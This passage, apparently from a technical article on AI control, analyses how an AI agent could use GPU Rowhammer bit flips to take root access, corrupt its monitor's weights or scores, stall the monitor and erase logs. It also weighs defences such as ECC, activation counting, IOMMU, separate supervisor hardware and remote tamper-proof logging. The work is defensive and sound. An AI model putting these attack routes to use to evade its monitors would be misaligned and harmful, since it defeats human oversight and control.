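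As a compromise, a company could allow only approved library functions, such as matrix multiplication. This would remove most of the control over memory that the attackers had, but library functions also read memory heavily, so the company would need to test the restriction.

An operator could also let agents run GPU code only on cards that have resisted the known attacks, though a better method might succeed on those too. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM or GDDR6X (a faster relative of GDDR6), or on newer cards with GDDR6. Operators would need to know which GPUs and memory types they have. After GPUThor, OSG, a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, asked its members to list theirs (OSG, 2026). Its pool had included two GDDR6 models, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, that NVIDIA has not confirmed as vulnerable.

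### Error correction and the vendors' advice

NVIDIA first responded to GPU Rowhammer by advising users to turn on ECC. Its July 2025 notice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. AMD gave similar advice in December 2025, after a report from Lin and colleagues. Its bulletin listed its GDDR6 products and said that ECC would fix or report the corrupted data. GPUThor later showed that NVIDIA's ECC does not always do this, because it can process three bit flips as if they were one. AMD's bulletin includes no test of AMD's ECC for the same weakness.

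Lin and colleagues report that ECC on GDDR6 cards makes programs up to 10% slower and takes up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card. Against GPUThor, ECC mainly delays the attacker, who first needs to run a search that takes about four days.

NVIDIA's August 2026 notice no longer treats ECC as sufficient. As OSG summarises it, NVIDIA recommends five measures together:

- ECC on every GPU that supports it
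- an IOMMU that the operator has checked is working
- data-centre products where security matters most
- monitoring of memory errors, unexpected resets and row repairs
- a review of who shares each GPU

A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. Data-centre products help partly because they can confine a detected error to one program. Some Blackwell GPUs can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated repairs fail. Lin and colleagues expect this to slow attacks that use detected errors, but not to prevent them. They suggest stronger codes such as Chipkill, which can tolerate the failure of an entire memory chip, but these would probably use more memory and bandwidth than current ECC.

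### Memory that counts activations

A more fundamental defence is to refresh threatened rows before any bit flips. DDR5 has an optional feature for this, per-row activation counting (PRAC). The memory chip counts activations of every row, whereas target row refresh tracks only a few rows. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the memory controller, which can continue normal traffic for up to 180 nanoseconds and must then pause while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows.

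*Chronus* (Canpolat, Yağlıkçı et al., 2025) calculated the maximum number of times a row could be activated under PRAC before its neighbours were protected, and concluded that PRAC can protect memory in which as few as 20 activations cause a flip. The weakest GDDR6 cells in the GPUThor tests needed about 12,300 activations to flip. RowPress, which keeps rows open for longer, would use up some of that margin because it can lower the threshold by a factor of 10 to 100. If the same factor applied to GDDR6, the threshold would be roughly 120 to 1,200 activations, still well within PRAC's range.

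Because PRAC updates a counter at every activation, a bank needs 36 nanoseconds instead of 15 to close one row and prepare for the next. In simulations of current memory, Canpolat and colleagues found an average slowdown of 9.7%. For future memory whose bits flip after 20 activations, the slowdown was 81.2%. In *Loaded Dice*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a slowdown of 2.2% for slower DDR5 and 14% for the fastest, and cite an estimate that the counters make the core of a memory chip about 9% larger. They are uncertain whether manufacturers will adopt PRAC widely in DDR5.

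Both teams designed cheaper alternatives. Chronus stores the counters separately from the data, so the chip can update them while it serves requests. PrISM, from Woo and colleagues, does without a counter for every row. It randomly samples 7 of every 72 activations and remembers the sampled rows for 41 rounds. If a row comes up again while it is still in that history, the chip schedules an extra refresh of its neighbours. A row that an attacker activates once per round has a 7/72 chance of selection each time, so the chance that it appears in the history at least once is

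1 − (1 − 7/72)⁴¹ ≈ 98%.

An ordinary program rarely returns to the same row so persistently and therefore triggers few extra refreshes.

| Design | Average slowdown in simulation | Other costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRAC | 9.7% (Canpolat and colleagues), 2.2% to 14% (Woo and colleagues) | 18.4% more memory energy, about 9% more chip area |
| Chronus | under 0.1% | 10.3% more memory energy |
| PrISM | 0.2% | 625 bytes of fast memory per bank |

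The Chronus figures are for memory whose bits are assumed to flip after 1,000 activations, and the PrISM figure is for an assumed threshold of 500. Lin and colleagues also recommend activation counting for GPUs, but note that nobody has established its overhead on them. A company cannot add activation counting to cards it already owns.

### When the defence delays the monitor

An attacker can slow other programs by triggering a defence that pauses memory. In *JENGA*, Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple single-core computer with PRAC, of the kind that might control a vehicle or a medical device. One program left many of PRAC's counters close to their limit, using only memory that it did not share with a second program. When the second program ran, its ordinary memory accesses set off a series of protective refreshes, each of which stalled the whole memory. The delays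 reached 200% of the longest time the second program should have needed.

Abgrall and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the delay. In their main configuration, it is roughly

extra delay ≤ min(*R*, *A*) × 365 nanoseconds,

where *R* is the number of rows the attacker has prepared and *A* is the number of row activations the victim makes. With all 65,536 rows of a bank prepared and a victim that uses memory heavily, the limit is about 24 milliseconds, or 25 with the ordinary refreshes that fall due in the meantime.

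That delay would probably matter little for a language model that takes a second to score a command, but a small watchdog program that had to cut a network connection within 10 milliseconds could miss its deadline. The calculation also assumes the attacker prepares the counters only once. An agent on another core could perhaps keep preparing them while the monitor worked, which the single-core simulation did not test.

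Companies should therefore base a monitor's deadline on its slowest possible response under attack, and pause the agent whenever the monitor misses that deadline. The agent could then use PRAC to slow its own work, but not to run a command unchecked.

### Cutting the link to the monitor

The second condition is a physical link between the agent's activity and the monitor's hardware. Giving the monitor its own accelerator removes the link that Rowhammer needs within GPU memory. Having the agent and the monitor take turns on one GPU is not enough, because Lin and colleagues altered other programs' data and code on a GPU shared in this way.

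A dedicated card need not cost much per agent. If an agent produces 230 log entries an hour and the monitor uses half a second of GPU time on each, that takes 115 seconds an hour, so one card could serve about 30 agents. However, if the card failed, all 30 would have to stop.

Using a second card in the same server still leaves the two cards linked through the host. The IOMMU is meant to close that link, and most servers already have one, so the main work is configuring and checking it. According to OSG, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated attack on the host. This is true of attacks that exploit detected errors, but the GPUBreach attack and GPUThor's silent corruption both led to root access with the IOMMU on.

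Both attacks exploited the driver's trust in data from the GPU. Lin and colleagues propose that the driver copy everything from the GPU into a separate buffer and check it before use. This would block the last step of the attack on the host but would not protect a monitor whose weights are on the same GPU.

### A separate processor for the supervisor

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a more complete separation for AI models that might try to escape. A normal hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, runs on the same processor cores as the programs it controls. Guillotine gives the supervising software its own cores and memory, and no wiring connects the model's cores to that memory, so a corrupted page table on the model's side could not expose the supervisor's data.

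The supervisor can pause the model's cores, read their memory and switch them off. To use a network, disk or GPU, the model has to write a request in a small region of memory, the only one it shares with the supervisor. The supervisor examines the request and contacts the device itself. It would have to copy each request before checking it. Otherwise, the model might change the request after the check, or use it to mislead the supervisor much as GPUBreach misled NVIDIA's driver.

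Guillotine also shuts down and disconnects its cables when it detects signs of hardware trouble. The supervisor and an administrator's console exchange regular "heartbeat" messages, and a shutdown follows if either side stops receiving them or if a supervisor core has an unexpected hardware error. Five of the seven administrators must agree to loosen restrictions, but three can tighten them. An AI system would therefore need to manipulate five administrators, whether to loosen the restrictions or to prevent the others from tightening them.

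Even with separate cores and memory, the model and the supervisor run in one machine and may share a power supply and cooling, so heavy work by the model could slow the supervisor or, in the worst case, shut both down. Experiments on voltage suggest that causing a specific error this way would be very difficult. The data link is a bigger concern because the supervisor has to read the model's messages, and these could exploit a software bug or persuade an AI monitor that a harmful request is safe.

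The GPU is also a weak point. Mickens and colleagues do not specify how the supervisor detects misbehaviour. If it uses a large AI model, that model will probably need a GPU. Running it on the same GPU as the agent's model would restore the hardware link between supervisor and agent that the separate cores removed.

Guillotine is a design, and the paper reports no working prototype or measured overhead. Some of its parts already exist. Apple's devices have a separate security processor that limits how often the main processor can interrupt it, and Amazon's Nitro servers handle networking and storage on separate cards. These products suggest that this kind of hardware separation is practical to manufacture, although neither was built to contain an AI system.

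### Making faults harder to aim

Other measures target the third condition, precision. Lin and colleagues suggest protecting page tables with message authentication codes, short values that the hardware computes from each entry with a secret key. If a bit flips, the entry no longer matches its code, and the agent cannot compute a new code without the key. With a code of *k* bits, a corrupted entry passes by chance with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which for 40 bits is about one in a trillion. Lin and colleagues think these codes could stop their page-table attack completely. An attacker could still crash the machine, and the overhead on GPUs is unknown.

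A company can protect a monitor's weights without new hardware by regularly comparing them with a stored fingerprint. A card that reads 700 GB per second could scan 8 GB of weights in about 11 milliseconds, so a check every minute would take very little time. The program doing the comparison would also have to be safe from the agent, and it would miss an altered mathematics library. Sending the monitor a few known bad commands would test both the weights and the library.

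Dissimilar hardware makes it harder to disable two monitors with one method. Suppose one in eight card types has a weakness that an agent can exploit. The chance that both monitors are vulnerable would be 12.5% if they ran on identical cards and about 1.6% if they ran on two unrelated types. The GPUThor results, with many flips on the A6000 and none on the A30, show that card types can differ this much. The company would have to maintain two sets of software, and it could not require the monitors' scores to match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. Both monitors could still fail from a common cause if their cards had the same memory chips or their software had the same bug.

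Hardware measures are less useful against the fourth condition, skill and inclination. Mickens and colleagues want to hide the supervisor's details from the model, which would slow an agent that had to plan around the supervisor. Cutting off internet access would keep an agent from downloading published attack code, but a capable model might be able to rewrite that code from what it learned in training.

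### What an alarm is worth

The fifth condition is that no alarm stops the agent in time. In the first published GPUThor test with ECC on, 11 of 12 uncorrected errors raised an alarm. If errors are independent, the first one an attacker causes would have about an 8% chance of raising no alarm. The larger, later test lowers that estimate to about 1%.

Both estimates are based on one silent error on one card. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38% for the first test and from 0.03% to 6% for the second, and neither accounts for differences between cards. An attacker who first locates usable flips without setting off the alarm can also succeed much more often than either estimate implies.

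The alarm protects the monitor only if somebody treats it as a possible attack. Suppose the operator assumes that the card is faulty, resets it and lets the agent continue. GPUThor caused about one detected error an hour, so the chance of at least one silent error within a day would be

1 − (94/95)²⁴ ≈ 22%.

A silent error might be useless to the agent, but the operator would get no warning of it. The system should therefore suspend the agent automatically after any uncorrectable error, and resume it only after someone has checked what it was running. With the IOMMU off, suspension would come too late, because the attack on the host finishes within a millisecond of the error.

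Corrected errors give an earlier warning. GPUThor caused at most about 1,500 flips an hour on the A6000 with ECC off. If ECC corrected flips at a similar rate, an alarm set at 20 corrections an hour would go off within a minute. A patient agent could work more slowly, and an operator who checked only once a day might find that the counter had already stopped rising. Lin and colleagues leave detailed testing of this kind of monitoring to future work. They also point out that silent errors do not trigger row repairs, so a card with no recent repairs may still have been attacked.

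### Remote records and security standards

An agent with root access could erase these warnings from its own server, so the company should send error counts and log entries to another machine as they occur. At 10 KB each, 230 entries an hour come to only 2.3 MB an hour. The receiving machine should accept new entries but reject changes to old ones, and a hash chain can confirm that the old entries haven't changed.

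Security standards for AI data centres focus more on theft than on these risks. Mickens and colleagues describe the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. From the second level up, a developer keeps the model's weights only on servers. The top two levels require the model to run in a confidential computing environment, which uses hardware to hide the model's data from the rest of the machine. These rules could make a private monitor's weights harder to study. A company could follow them and still put the monitor on the same card as the agent, because the levels address people stealing a model rather than a model corrupting its monitor.

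### One server or two

The company in the opening example could deploy its monitor in two ways. In both, the agent's server has an A6000 GPU with ECC enabled, the server's IOMMU is on, and the agent is allowed to run GPU code. In the first, the monitor, log and sandbox are also on that server. In the second, the monitor has its own machine, which receives every command before the command runs, keeps the log and controls the agent's connection to the outside world. An ordinary network cable joins the two machines, and neither can directly access the other's memory.

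1. Access to suitable hardware. The agent has it in both cases. Moving the monitor does nothing to the A6000's weak cells, so the company would have to restrict GPU code or replace the card.

2. A physical link to the monitor's hardware. On one server, the agent and monitor share GPU memory, host memory and a driver. With two machines, no published GPU attack reaches the monitor's memory. The machines may still share a power supply or cooling, which could stop the monitor but would be very unlikely to change a chosen score.

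3. Enough precision. On one server, a single well-placed error in a page table could expose the monitor, the log and the sandbox's rules. Lin and colleagues have shown this kind of takeover with both protections on, though from only one silent corruption. With two machines, the same error would give the agent control of its own server only. It could then run commands there without sending them for review, or send harmless ones in their place.

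4. Skill and inclination. The agent's motives are the same in both cases. On one server, it could adapt published attack code. With two machines, it would also need to break into the monitor's machine or deceive the monitor, and current models are much better at software attacks than they are known to be at hardware ones.

5. No alarm in time. The search for usable flips took four days on the A6000. If an operator has a 5% chance of noticing it each day, the agent has an 81% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95⁴). If the chance of noticing is 50% a day, the agent's chance falls to 6%. A separate machine that collects error counts should make noticing more likely, and the agent could not erase the counts it had already sent. The company could get this benefit in the first deployment as well by sending the counts elsewhere.

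The second deployment is much safer because no GPU attack published so far would meet the second condition there. Most of that advantage would disappear if the program that enforces the monitor's decisions stayed on the agent's server, where an agent with root access could switch it off. If the monitor controlled the outside connection, the agent would still have to get its traffic past a machine whose memory it cannot reach.
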